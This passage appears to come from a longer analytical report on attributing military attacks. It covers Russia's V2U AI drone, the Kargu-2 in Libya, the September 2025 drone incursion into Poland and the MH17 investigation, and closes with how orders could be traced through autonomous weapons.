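| Airframe and warhead | Design, factory markings | Whether the drone carried explosives |
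| Motors, batteries and chips | Maker, production date, sometimes the distributor | Very little |
| Radio and SIM card | The network it used, who bought the card | Whether anyone could steer it in flight |
| Navigation unit | A match with earlier drones | Launch point and programmed route |
| Stored images and software | Version, origin of any AI model | Where it could navigate, what it treated as a target |

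A crash or the drone's own warhead may destroy the most useful parts, and an operator can encrypt the memory.

### Recognising AI in the V2U

On June 9, 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, published an examination of the V2U, a Russian drone that searches for a target and dives into it with a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that HUR first noticed the drone in September 2024, at a public military display in Kazan, Russia. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025.

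The clearest sign of onboard AI was the computer, built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin module, which can run image-recognition models and is far more powerful than an ordinary autopilot needs. The drone also had a high-quality camera, a laser sensor pointing at the ground and a 128-gigabyte drive. HUR thought the drone navigated by comparing the camera's pictures with terrain images on the drive. The drone had only one satellite navigation module, probably because Ukraine jams satellite signals so heavily that Russia had stopped relying on them.

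HUR qualified some of these claims more than others. In the version Interfax-Ukraine carried, the agency used "probably" for the claim about satellite signals and "presumably" for the one about terrain images. But *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes it as saying, without qualification, that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets". The hardware is no better evidence of autonomous targeting than of navigation, since a Jetson can run either kind of program.

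The V2Us that HUR described also had a modem that let an operator watch the camera's video and fly the drone by hand. An investigator therefore could not tell from one of these wrecks whether the drone or an operator had chosen the target.

Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reports that Ukrainians later found at least three V2Us with no modem. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who inspects recovered drones, concluded that this version navigates and attacks without an operator. The missing modem is much better evidence of autonomy than a powerful chip, because without a radio link nobody could have picked the target after launch. It doesn't show whether the software chose the target or only used the camera to find coordinates that somebody had entered beforehand.

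In 2026 Beskrestnov described a similar find. TechRadar reports that a Molniya, a cheaper Russian drone, had struck a Ukrainian facility with only a camera and a computer on board and no visible control antenna. But Russia has also equipped a version of the V2U with a modem that lets an operator control it in real time, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*. Investigators who identify a wreck as a V2U therefore have to check which version it is before they can say whether a person was steering it.

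Analysts have disagreed about how autonomous these drones are. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. By April 2026, Bondar had judged in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, citing the V2U's missing radio parts, its computer and its behaviour in the field. The wrecks without modems support Bondar's view, at least for those drones. "Likely" still seems the right word, because nobody has published what the recovered software does when shown a tank, a truck or an empty road.

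If investigators recovered working software, they could feed it thousands of pictures and record which objects it picked, which would be the drone's equivalent of replaying an AI agent. They could also compare the model's weights with those of known models, although a match would have the same limits as one for a model found on a seized computer.

### Where the parts came from

Most of the V2U's components were Chinese. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a motor from Shanghai Dualsky Models, a speed controller from T-Motor and a circuit board from Leetop. It also lists a Sony light sensor from Japan, a relay from TE Connectivity in Ireland, a Swiss microcontroller, and a computer module and wireless adapter from the United States.

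Bondar studied 705 of the parts that make AI possible (processors, memory units and sensors) from Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. American firms accounted for about 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Chinese firms accounted for less than 9% of the total. The nationality of the parts would therefore mislead an investigator trying to identify who operated the V2U, because its body would suggest China and its AI hardware would suggest the United States.

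Tracing a commercial part usually works as follows:

1. Investigators read the maker's name, model number and, if nobody has scraped it off, the serial number.
2. The maker looks up which distributor bought that part or batch.
3. The distributor names its customer.
4. Investigators follow the part through any further resales until the records stop.

Sales records tend to end before the parts reach an army, and the last buyer on record may be a trading company that has never handled a drone. Nvidia said, in a reply quoted by Tom's Hardware, that its Jetson modules were not available in Russia and that it would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls, but somebody was evidently reselling them. The Institute for Science and International Security studied another Russian drone, the Lancet-3, and found that Russia depends on extensive procurement networks for foreign components,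 many of them civilian.

This makes the method good for identifying suppliers, which is mostly what Ukraine wants from it. Militarnyi's *New Components and Foreign Parts Manufactured in 2025 Discovered in Shahed Drones* reports that Ukrainian officials passed their findings to other governments to help them close gaps in sanctions. The method is much worse for identifying users, because the same Jetson module is on sale to farmers, universities and other armies. Some Ukrainian long-range drones also reportedly match terrain in much the same way, so finding a Jetson in a wreck does little to distinguish between military suspects.

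Some parts narrow the list of possible operators. The V2U's warhead was a military product, apparently made in 2024, and its modem came from the Russian company Microdrive. The display in Kazan was probably better evidence than either part, because it showed Russian tank cadets with what looked like the same drone five months before anyone reported it in combat. Production dates can also help, because a drone containing a chip made in 2025 cannot have been captured in 2024 and relaunched to incriminate its first owner.

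The modem in the V2U held a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile carrier. The card is better evidence of where the drone's operator expected it to fly than of who the operator was, since Russia would also need a Ukrainian network to connect a drone over Ukraine. Without that context, the card might suggest that a Ukrainian had flown the drone.

### What the memory could show about orders

The terrain images on the drive might show the same thing more precisely, because a drone that navigates by matching images needs images of the places it will cross. In its account, HUR explained what the images were for but did not use them to reconstruct any particular mission.

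How much such images would prove depends on how many the drive can hold. A 128-gigabyte drive could hold uncompressed colour images of an area roughly the size of Denmark at one metre per pixel. If a drone with such a drive crashed in Poland and the drive held only images of a narrow strip of Polish countryside, somebody almost certainly planned the flight. But with ordinary compression, the drive could hold images of the whole of Poland, and an operator might load every drone with the same large map. Polish images would then show much less about one drone's route.

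The software might also contain a list of the objects the drone treats as targets, which is the closest thing to an order that an autonomous drone carries. An attack on the Ukrainian village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 shows why this list matters. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle, apparently recognising one another by the colours painted on their wings, and then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and at people in a nearby market.

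Long War Journal suggests that the AI may have mistaken civilians for soldiers, or that its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because troops on both sides use them. Calibre Defence notes that tanks and howitzers are fairly easy for such a system to recognise, whereas a car full of soldiers looks like any other car. If "car" was on the target list, the attack on the vehicles was a directed action, even though no person chose those particular cars. If the list contained only military vehicles and the software misidentified what it saw, the order did not cover what the drones hit. Neither explanation accounts well for why the drones hit people in the market, unless they were aiming at the vehicles around them.

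All of this assumes that the seven drones had no operator. Beskrestnov inferred their autonomy partly from how they flew, and V2Us still had modems at that time, so someone watching the video could have picked the targets. The same problem had come up in reports of an earlier attack in Libya.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2020, forces allied with Libya's Government of National Accord drove back General Khalifa Haftar's troops. The UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) named the Turkish STM Kargu-2 among the weapons used against the retreating troops. Many readers took this to mean that an autonomous weapon had hunted people for the first time. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) quoted the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who wrote that such an event would open "a new chapter in autonomous weapons".

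The International Committee of the Red Cross teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's wording, which was less definite. The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The "or" leaves unclear which weapons hit whom. "Remotely engaged" could describe a weapon under a person's control at least as well as one choosing its own targets.

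Most of the excitement came from the next sentence in the panel's account, which described the systems as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". This describes what the weapon could do. A Kargu-2 that found a truck by itself might leave the same wreck as one that an operator guided there by video, so the wreck might not show whether the capability was used.

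Even the Kargu-2's ability to strike autonomously is disputed. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could do so. STM has commercial and legal reasons to deny this, so its denial is weak evidence, but the panel published no examination of the software that would contradict it. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) reads the panel's account as describing a possible use of autonomous weapons, and notes that the panel did not say for certain that the weapons had killed anyone.

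To show that a Kargu-2 had attacked by itself, the panel would have needed a record of the flight, such as the log from the operator's control station or radio recordings showing that the link to the operator was down when the drone dived. A wreck with no radio, like those of the later V2Us, would also have helped.

As with exploit_agent, an autonomous attack in Libya would still have been directed, because somebody launched the weapon to destroy a retreating convoy. It can be harder to determine whether someone ordered a drone's actions when the drone has no AI.

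### The night of September 9, 2025

At about 11:30 p.m. on September 9, 2025, during a Russian drone and missile attack on Ukraine, the first of a series of drones flew into Polish airspace. The last crossed the border at about 6:30 the next morning. Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on enemy targets inside a NATO country.

Most of the drones were Gerberas, cheap Russian decoys that overload air defences by imitating the Shahed, a larger attack drone. By September 11, Polish prosecutors had identified at least three of them, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025). Provisionally identifying the operator therefore took about a day, but it did not establish whether the operator had deliberately sent the drones to Poland.

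Clingendael (2025), a Dutch research institute, reports that the Kremlin denied planning any strikes on Polish territory and complained that nobody had proved the drones were Russian. SETA's *NATO member Poland shoots down Russian drones in unprecedented 'airspace violation'* summarises the Kremlin's position: the drones were aimed at Ukraine, and any violation of NATO airspace was unintentional. *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (Bryjka and Wójtowicz, 2025) reports that Russian disinformation channels started blaming Ukraine while the drones were still in the air.

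Investigators eventually linked the drones to Russia by their flight paths as well as their design. The flight paths matter because Ukraine could in principle have collected and relaunched fallen Gerberas. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) reports that investigators traced the paths back to mobile launchers in the Russian regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod and in occupied parts of Ukraine. Several drones had crossed Belarus on the way.

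### Could so many drones have strayed?

Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, accepted that one or two drones might have crossed the border because of a technical malfunction, but said that it "defies imagination" that 19 had done so by accident (Newsday, 2025). *Russia's drone incursions* (2025), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports that earlier incidents had involved only one or two drones.

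The argument is very strong if the drones went astray independently. Suppose Russia launches 400 drones in a night and each has a 1% chance of wandering into Poland. On average four will, and the probability of 19 or more is less than one in ten million. But drones flying in the same area can all go off course for the same reason. If a Ukrainian jamming station diverts a whole group into Poland on one night in 200, the probability of a large accidental incursion on any given night is about 0.5%, more than 50,000 times higher than if the drones strayed independently.

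The number therefore rules out a series of separate malfunctions, but not a single shared cause. Nothing similar had happened before, which counts against a shared cause, because Russia had fired at least 35,698 attack drones at Ukraine since January, almost every night, and Ukraine had been jamming them throughout. But Russia had not deliberately sent a large group of drones into Poland before either. Both explanations require something unusual to have happened that night, so the lack of similar incidents is weaker evidence against a shared cause than it first seems.

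The spread of launch sites is more useful evidence. A crew loading the wrong route file could explain a group of stray drones from one launcher, but it is unlikely to explain stray drones from three Russian regions and occupied Ukraine. That leaves interference along the route as the main innocent explanation.

### Jamming and spoofing

Belarus, Russia's ally, said on the first day that some of the drones had lost their course because of jamming. Jamming and spoofing are the two main ways to interfere with a drone's navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the drone can no longer use it to find its position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the drone miscalculates its position.

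Thomas Withington, an expert on electronic warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the Associated Press that a jammed drone would land or turn back towards its starting point, while a spoofed one could fly off course, crash or land. Ash Alexander-Cooper, of a company that makes anti-drone technology, said Russia now programs some drones with the target as their "home", so they keep flying towards it when they lose the signal. On either description, a jammed drone would not fly far into Poland unless its target was there.

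Military drones also have inertial navigation, which uses gyroscopes and the last known position to estimate where the drone is without outside signals. Withington argued that drones navigating this way could have got so far into Poland only if Russia had given them a mission there. He may be right, but the argument holds only if the drones had stopped using satellite signals. A spoofed drone that keeps using a false satellite position may keep correcting its course in the wrong direction for hours.

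The crash sites do not clearly favour either explanation. Prosecutors listed wreckage in five provinces. One drone reached Mniszków in central Poland, about 300 kilometres from Belarus, and another reached Oleśno in the north, about 80 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Drones with a single target would have come down closer together. Lost drones would be expected to scatter like this, but so would drones sent to find gaps in Polish radar coverage.

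An investigator should not treat the number of drones, the distance they flew and how widely they scattered as three separate clues, because either strong spoofing that night or a decision to test Poland's defences could explain all three.

Polish investigators could compare each flight path with a map of the interference. If the drones turned west where Ukraine was spoofing satellite signals, that would support the innocent explanation. If they flew straight to Poland or turned where there was no interference, somebody had probably programmed the route. Poland has not released the tracks, so outsiders cannot check.

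According to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*, Belarus also claimed that it had shot down some stray drones before they reached Poland and had exchanged information with Polish and Lithuanian forces. Belarus, as Russia's ally, would be somewhat more likely to help if the drones had strayed than if Russia had sent them deliberately. But Russia might not have told Belarus about a test, or might have welcomed Belarus's warning as cover.

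### Decoys, fuel and SIM cards

The high proportion of decoys looks suspicious, because a government that wanted to test NATO's reactions without killing anyone would choose decoys. Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed decoys with armed Shaheds in its attacks on Ukraine. If half the drones over Ukraine were decoys and 20 of them strayed at random, the chance that all 20 would be decoys is about one in a million.

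The strays may not have been a random sample, which weakens the calculation. Cheap decoys may have poorer protection against spoofing, or may fly separate routes to draw fire away from the Shaheds. Some of the drones over Poland may also have been armed. According to UNITED24 Media's *Absolutely Real Threat* (2025), Polish general Maciej Klisz said in November 2025 that investigators had confirmed explosives in several drones. A decoy can also carry a warhead, and the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *WAR & SANCTIONS* (2025) describes a small Shahed-like decoy that can reportedly carry up to 15 kilograms.

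According to Rzeczpospolita, drones that got far into Poland fell because they ran out of fuel. The empty tanks do not show whether the drones were lost or on one-way test flights, since they would have flown until the fuel ran out in either case. The amount of fuel they started with might show which, because a drone whose target was in western Ukraine would have had little use for enough fuel to reach central Poland. However, an operator might fill every tank regardless of the target.

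Investigators also found Polish SIM cards in some of the drones. A drone with a Polish card could connect to mobile networks in Poland and perhaps report its position or send back pictures, so the cards suggest that somebody expected it to fly there. But according to Rzeczpospolita, the Ukrainian website Defense Express noted in September 2025 that modems with Polish and Lithuanian cards had turned up in Russian equipment two months earlier. Russia might have been preparing flights into both countries, or its technicians might have been installing whatever foreign cards they could get, since a Polish card can also work abroad.

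Suppose Polish SIM cards turned up in 60% of deliberate incursions and 20% of accidental ones. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 3, so finding the cards would raise the probability that Russia sent the drones into Poland deliberately from 50% to 75%. If drones over Ukraine carried Polish SIM cards just as often, the ratio would fall to about 1. Investigators could check this on the many wrecks in Ukraine.

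The purchase records might have led investigators to a person in Poland, as the email accounts in the Sony case led to a programmer. 24 Канал's *Польща закрила справу щодо атаки російських БпЛА* (2026) reports that investigators would not say whether somebody had stolen the cards or bought them illegally.

### What officials concluded, and when

Politicians concluded within days that the incursion was deliberate. On September 12 the foreign ministers of Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine accused Russia of a "deliberate and coordinated strike". Sydorenko (2025) reports that Poland's deputy foreign minister told the UN Security Council the same day that nobody could dismiss 19 violations over seven hours as accidental, and that Poland's president and Germany's defence minister also called the incursion deliberate.

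NATO was more cautious. On the first day, a NATO source told Reuters that the alliance was not treating the incursion as an attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO jets shoot down Russian drones in Poland* (2025). General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that nobody yet knew whether the incursion was intentional, or even how many drones there had been. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, called it reckless and unacceptable whatever Russia had intended. That position allowed NATO to begin a new air defence operation, Eastern Sentry, without settling whether the incursion was intentional. It does not appear to have published a finding on intent since.

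A missile from an allied fighter wrecked a house in the village of Wyryki. hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) identifies the fighter as an F-35. Early reports had blamed a drone's explosives, according to PCH24.pl's *Zeszłoroczny atak dronów niewyjaśniony. Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo* (2026). Six months after the incursion, prosecutors were still waiting for experts to confirm what types of drone had entered the country and how many had carried explosives, according to European Pravda's *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025* (2026).

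| Question | Answer in the first days | Answer by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many drones entered Poland? | 19, then 21 | More than 30, at 27 locations |
| Were they armed? | Prosecutors found no explosives in the first wrecks they examined | Most were not; Poland keeps details of those it shot down secret |
| What hit the house in Wyryki? | A drone | A missile from an allied fighter |
| Where did they come from? | Russia | Three Russian regions and occupied Ukraine |
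| Did Russia send them on purpose? | "Yes" from Poland's government, "not yet known" from NATO's commander | No public finding |

On October 6, 2026, almost 13 months after the incursion, Rzeczpospolita reported that the military section of the prosecutor's office in Lublin had closed the case. Prosecutors had failed to identify who ordered or controlled the flights. A spokesperson, Marcin Kozak, said most of the file was secret or top secret, including the reasons for the decision.

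The closure does not mean that the drones strayed, because a criminal investigation is meant to find someone to charge and can fail even if everyone involved is sure which army was responsible. According to the newspaper's own information, the investigators leaned towards the view that Russia had released the drones to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. But their official answer is in the secret part of the file, and they have not published a probability or confidence level.

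On the public evidence, Russia seems likely to have sent at least some of the drones on purpose, mainly because they came from several launch areas, most were decoys and some carried Polish SIM cards. This judgement warrants low confidence because outsiders have not seen the flight paths and nobody has ruled out spoofing. A third possibility is that Russian planners routed decoys close to the border, knowing that some might cross it but largely unconcerned about that risk.

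On September 17, 2026, Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk warned that Russia was planning drone or rocket strikes on countries that support Ukraine and would present them as accidents. He thought the aim would be to "paralyze or at least weaken the motivation of NATO countries" to defend the victim (Ciobanu, 2026, *Poland warns Russia is planning drone or rocket strikes on NATO territory*). If he is right, Russia needs to create only enough doubt to slow the allies down, and the doubt after the 2025 incursion lasted more than a year.

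A programmed route from one of the wrecks or a recording of the launch crews receiving their orders could remove much of that doubt. Poland may have one or both in its secret files.

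## Intercepted communications: the MH17 investigation

On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. Russian-backed fighters of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic (DPR) were fighting the Ukrainian army in the area. Investigators obtained hundreds of recorded phone calls, including some between the men who moved the weapon. The recordings helped convict three men and led investigators close to President Putin, but they did not show who gave the order to fire.

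The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine investigated the crash together as the Joint Investigation Team (JIT). Dutch prosecutors then put four DPR commanders on trial, none of whom attended.

### The fragments

The weapon was a Buk, a Soviet-designed system that fires anti-aircraft missiles from a tracked vehicle. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) describes three pieces of metal that identified it. The first, from the body of a crew member in the cockpit, had the shape of a broken bow tie, and only the newer type of Buk warhead contains bow-tie fragments. The defence objected that this piece weighed only 5.7 grams, while a whole fragment weighs 8.1. But when experts detonated a warhead, some of its bow-tie fragments weighed only 2.5 grams afterwards. The other two pieces, lodged in the aircraft's frame and a cockpit window,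 matched parts of a Buk missile.

The judges relied on fragments recovered from bodies and wreckage because loose metal in a war zone could have come from another weapon. The fragments did not show whose Buk had fired the missile. Ukraine had Buks too, and the defence suggested that one of those had fired it.

### The launcher's route

Photographs of a smoke trail, taken from two nearby towns, pointed to a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi, in DPR territory. Satellite images showed that a dark patch had appeared in the field after July 16, and that the tracks leading into it were as wide as a Buk's. A DPR fighter known as M58 testified that he saw the missile rise and then saw a launcher with one missile missing.

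Other photographs and videos showed a Buk launcher heading towards the field on a Volvo truck that day. Investigators used a phone number on the truck to find its owner, who said that DPR fighters had taken over his company nine days earlier, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020). The escort's phones had connected to one mast after another along the same route. A video from early the next morning showed the launcher on its way back to Russia, with one missile missing.

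The Joint Investigation Team (JIT) then compared 15 distinctive features of this launcher with older footage. It found the same vehicle in a convoy that had left the Russian city of Kursk on June 23, and traced it to the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade of the Russian army. The JIT's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023) explains that transport orders in officers' email accounts matched the convoy's route and number plates but did not state what the convoy was for.

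### What the calls added

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had been tapping DPR leaders' phones since the start of the conflict. It published some of the recordings on the evening of the crash, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of telecommunications*. In calls from that morning, separatists said that a Buk was on its way and had to go to "Pervomaiske".

The calls showed that Sergei Dubinskiy, a senior DPR commander, ordered the launcher's transport, that Leonid Kharchenko escorted it and had it guarded in the field, and that Igor Girkin, the DPR's defence minister, helped get it back to Russia afterwards. No recording showed that Girkin had known about the launcher before it fired, but the court convicted him because he had the authority to decide whether to use such a weapon and accepted attacks of this kind. It acquitted Oleg Pulatov, who knew about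 the launcher, because the evidence did not show that he had helped deploy it or could have stopped it.

Other calls pointed towards Moscow. In early June, Girkin asked Sergei Aksyonov, the Russian-backed leader of Crimea, for better anti-aircraft systems with trained crews. On June 7, Aksyonov's assistant said that a decision on military support would take another week because the only person who could make it was at a summit in France. The assistant said this person was not a general or the defence minister. Putin had been in France on June 5 and 6 to commemorate D-Day.

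The JIT also had specific information that the separatists' request for heavier air defences had gone to Putin and that somebody had granted it. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17* (2023) describes "strong indications" that Putin decided to supply the launcher, but says they fall short of conclusive evidence. Investigators do not know whether the request mentioned a Buk, or whether Russia had already decided to give this launcher to the DPR when the convoy left Kursk. Even proof of a decision to supply the launcher would not prove an order to fire it on July 17.

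### Were the recordings genuine?

The SBU worked for one side in the war, and it made the first selection of calls. It could therefore have forged recordings, or left out genuine ones that pointed elsewhere. Investigators tested the recordings in several ways:

- They measured which phone masts served the places that mattered, and compared the results with the call data.
- They asked phone companies in other countries for their own records of international calls.
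- They played calls to the participants and asked whether they recognised their voices.
- They compared what people said with news reports and other public material from the same days.
- They had forensic experts examine claims that someone had manipulated the recordings.

The foreign phone records are probably the best check against forgery because Ukraine could not have altered them, though they show only that a call took place, not what anyone said. To reduce the risk of selective evidence, investigators from other countries searched a much larger collection of calls. They started from each incriminating call and listened to other conversations on the same line.

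The prosecutors concluded that the intercepted calls were extremely unlikely to have been manipulated, and the court found that the calls it used were authentic. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have forged so many kinds of evidence so quickly without leaving a trace. That argument would be weaker today if the voices were the only evidence, since AI has made voices easy to clone, but it still applies when several people also filmed the launcher on the route the callers described.

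Pulatov raised a different objection, that the calls were real but the separatists had staged them to make Ukraine believe they had a working Buk. Tests for forgery cannot detect staging, because a staged call is a genuine recording. The court rejected his account because the launcher had gone where the callers said it was going, and had fired.

### Russia's objections

Russia mainly disputed the videos. At a press conference on September 17, 2018, its defence ministry called the footage of the launcher fabricated, TASS reported in *Russia presents audio recording proving Ukraine's complicity in MH17 tragedy*. The ministry argued, among other things, that parallel lines in a genuine picture would meet at a single point in the distance, but those in the footage did not.

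The Netherlands Forensic Institute, which had examined the footage in 2016, examined it again. Its experts explained that the test works only for lines known to be parallel, and nobody could be sure that a launcher resting on a trailer was parallel to the truck in front. The camera was also in a moving car and recorded each image line by line, which bends shapes slightly. When several experts tried the test, they each got different meeting points. Russia never handed over its own experts' reports.

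At the same press conference, Russia presented an intercept of its own. The ministry said it had recorded Ukrainian servicemen near Odesa in 2016, one of whom talked about shooting down "another Malaysian Boeing" (Euronews, 2018). Even if the recording is genuine, the remark is weak evidence, because a soldier could have made it as a grim joke two years after the crash without knowing who fired the missile.

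In December 2019 Russia challenged another video of the launcher, from the town of Snizhne. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group reports that, according to prosecutors, many of Russia's claims of manipulation contradicted one another. The court ordered a new examination of the video, which found no manipulation. The court also found that material from the Russian authorities had repeatedly turned out to be forged or showed clear signs of tampering. This damaged the credibility of Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk. The judges would accept the company's calculations of the launch site only if other experts could check them, but other experts could not.

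### Eleven years of findings

Within days of the crash, US officials wrote in their first assessment that a missile from separatist-held territory had "likely" brought down the aircraft. On July 22, 2014, intelligence officials told reporters that separatists had probably fired the missile by mistake, and that there was no evidence that the Russian government was directly involved.

DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* recounts that in September 2016 the JIT said it could prove which type of missile had hit the aircraft and that the weapon had come from Russia. In May 2018 the JIT named the 53rd brigade.

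In May 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken international air law in the downing of MH17. In July the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the passengers' right to life.

| Date | Source | Conclusion | How firmly stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | US officials | Separatists fired the missile, by mistake | "Likely" for the launch area, "probably" for the mistake |
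| September 28, 2016 | JIT | A Buk from Russia, fired from a separatist-held field | Investigators said they could prove it, but no court had tested it |
| May 24, 2018 | JIT | The Buk came from the 53rd brigade | Investigators' conclusion |
| November 17, 2022 | District Court of The Hague | Three men guilty of murder | No reasonable doubt about the missile and launch site; guilt "legally and conclusively proven" |
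| February 8, 2023 | JIT | Putin decided to supply the weapon | "Strong indications", not enough to prosecute |
| May 12, 2025 | ICAO council | Russia broke international air law | Claims "well founded in fact and in law" |
| July 9, 2025 | European Court of Human Rights | Russia responsible for the deaths | Beyond reasonable doubt that Russia provided the launcher |

Five days after the crash, US officials said that somebody had fired at the wrong aircraft, and this is still the accepted explanation. Investigators later proved where the launcher came from and who had moved it.

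### Who gave the order, and what did the crew know?

The Joint Investigation Team (2016) asked whether the crew had fired on their own decision or on orders from their superiors. It suspended its investigation in 2023 without establishing which.

The crew's own communications are missing. Investigators linked one phone number to a crew member, but it was active in Ukraine only on July 17, nobody had tapped it, and it had no contact with any phone the SBU was tapping. The JIT therefore worked from the brigade's records. It found 193 soldiers whom the army had sent to the border region before the launcher crossed into Ukraine, and looked for those who could operate a Buk. It identified three officers who may have been members of the crew or their superiors, but nobody could confirm that they were involved. Russia refused to answer questions about the crew, on the grounds that it had never had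 a Buk in eastern Ukraine.

Encryption hid the conversations of more senior people. On July 16, the DPR's prime minister, Alexander Borodai, phoned Andrei Burlaka, a general in Russia's security service, the FSB, and asked whether "our helicopters" were attacking near a town. Burlaka told him to switch on encryption. They spoke more than 20 times the next day, and investigators know the times of these calls but not their content. The number of calls is weak evidence that they discussed the Buk, because they talked almost every day and there was heavy fighting that week.

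The evidence about whether the crew knew the target was an airliner is better, though indirect. In the first hour, separatist sources reported shooting down a Ukrainian military transport aircraft. They began to blame Ukraine only when it became clear that the aircraft was civilian. M58 described the fighters' joy turning to horror. These reactions came from people on the crew's side of the war, and in M58's case from people near the launcher, but not from the crew itself.

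The launcher's limits could also explain a mistake. A Buk battalion normally has a separate radar vehicle and a command vehicle, but this launcher was working alone. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the judges accepted that the launcher's radar could recognise only friendly military aircraft and labelled everything else as hostile. They concluded that the crew had fired on purpose, "most likely" believing that the target was military.

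Only Russia could know what the crew had done to check the target, and it provided no information. The judges inferred from this and the other evidence that the crew had made no further checks. They did not decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, because Russia was legally responsible for both.

The Dutch court did not need to know who gave the order either. It held that the convicted men had no right to shoot at any aircraft, so a mistake about the type of aircraft did not make them innocent. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2020) had argued that the trial did not need to settle why somebody pressed the launch button. Courts can therefore hold people and states responsible without finding the order. A government that has just lost a naval base's fuel pumps has a more urgent reason to look for the order, because an ordered attack is more likely to be followed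 by another.

### If the launcher had been an AI system

A launcher operated by AI would not need a crew with phones. No public investigation like the MH17 case has traced an order through an autonomous weapon's communications, so most of what follows is inference.

Investigators would need the wording of the order, as with the V2U's target list. An order to fire at anything not identified as friendly would cover an airliner, even if the result horrified the operator.

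**Command links** are the closest replacement for the crew's phone. In a Buk, the vehicle's commander communicates with the battalion or brigade and is the only person on board who may launch a missile. An unmanned launcher might receive permission to launch by radio or satellite. An enemy can record an unencrypted link, as Iraqi militants did with video from American drones in the 2000s. Even if the link is encrypted, the enemy may still learn when someone sent a signal and from where. A short transmission from a headquarters seconds before the launch would suggest that a person had approved it, unless the headquarters sent such signals all day.

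**Mission uploads** contain the route, the targets and the rules for attacking them. They are better evidence than a radio signal because they can show what the operator told the system to do. But technicians can load them by cable before launch, leaving no transmission to intercept. Investigators would then need the machine itself or the messages of the people who prepared the file, much as the JIT found transport orders in officers' email accounts.

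**Software updates** might show that an operator had prepared many systems for an attack. If every launcher in a region received a new list of targets on the same night, somebody had probably planned an attack. Investigators who intercepted only a large encrypted file would learn much less, because it could be a routine update. A faulty update could also cause an attack that nobody ordered, so an update shortly before an attack is consistent with either a plan or a malfunction.

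**Traffic to a hosted model** would matter mainly for AI agents that attack computers. The agent has to contact its provider at every step, and someone watching the network could compare the times of these contacts with the times of the intruder's actions on the victim's machines. A close match over hundreds of steps would help identify the agent's network address, and perhaps its operator. The traffic would be encrypted, so investigators would still need the provider's session log to read the instructions.

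Officials' conversations would remain useful as evidence, because people would still have to decide to deploy the system and deal with the consequences. Four days after the crash, Borodai phoned a Russian number, asked for "the boss" and wanted advice on what to do with the aircraft's black box and what to tell the press. The Dutch court took this as evidence that the DPR answered to Moscow. A similar call after an AI attack might show who controlled the operator, but not whether that person had ordered the attack.

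### Surprise and attempts to stop the system

The separatists' reactions to MH17 are evidence of a mistake about the target but not of an unauthorised launch. They were surprised that an airliner had been hit, and an official who ordered a launch expecting a different target could react this way. An official who instead asks who ordered the launch probably did not order it.

The value of the second kind depends on who is speaking. To take invented figures, suppose an eavesdropper would hear such a question from the rival's top commander after 40% of undirected attacks and 5% of ordered ones. The likelihood ratio for an order would be 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, and hearing the question would lower the probability of an order from 50% to 11%. Now suppose the speaker is a deputy minister from whom the leadership often withholds information, and he would ask the question after 40% of undirected attacks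 and 30% of ordered ones. The ratio would be 0.75, and the probability would fall only to 43%.

Officials who suspect that someone is listening could also fake surprise. An attempt to stop the system is harder to fake if it comes early enough. An operator gives up part of the attack by cancelling an agent's access while it is still breaking into the base, but loses nothing by doing so after the pumps have failed. Removing evidence is more ambiguous. The separatists rushed the launcher back to Russia that night, which they would have had reason to do whether they had hit the airliner by mistake or on purpose.

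### When investigators hear nothing

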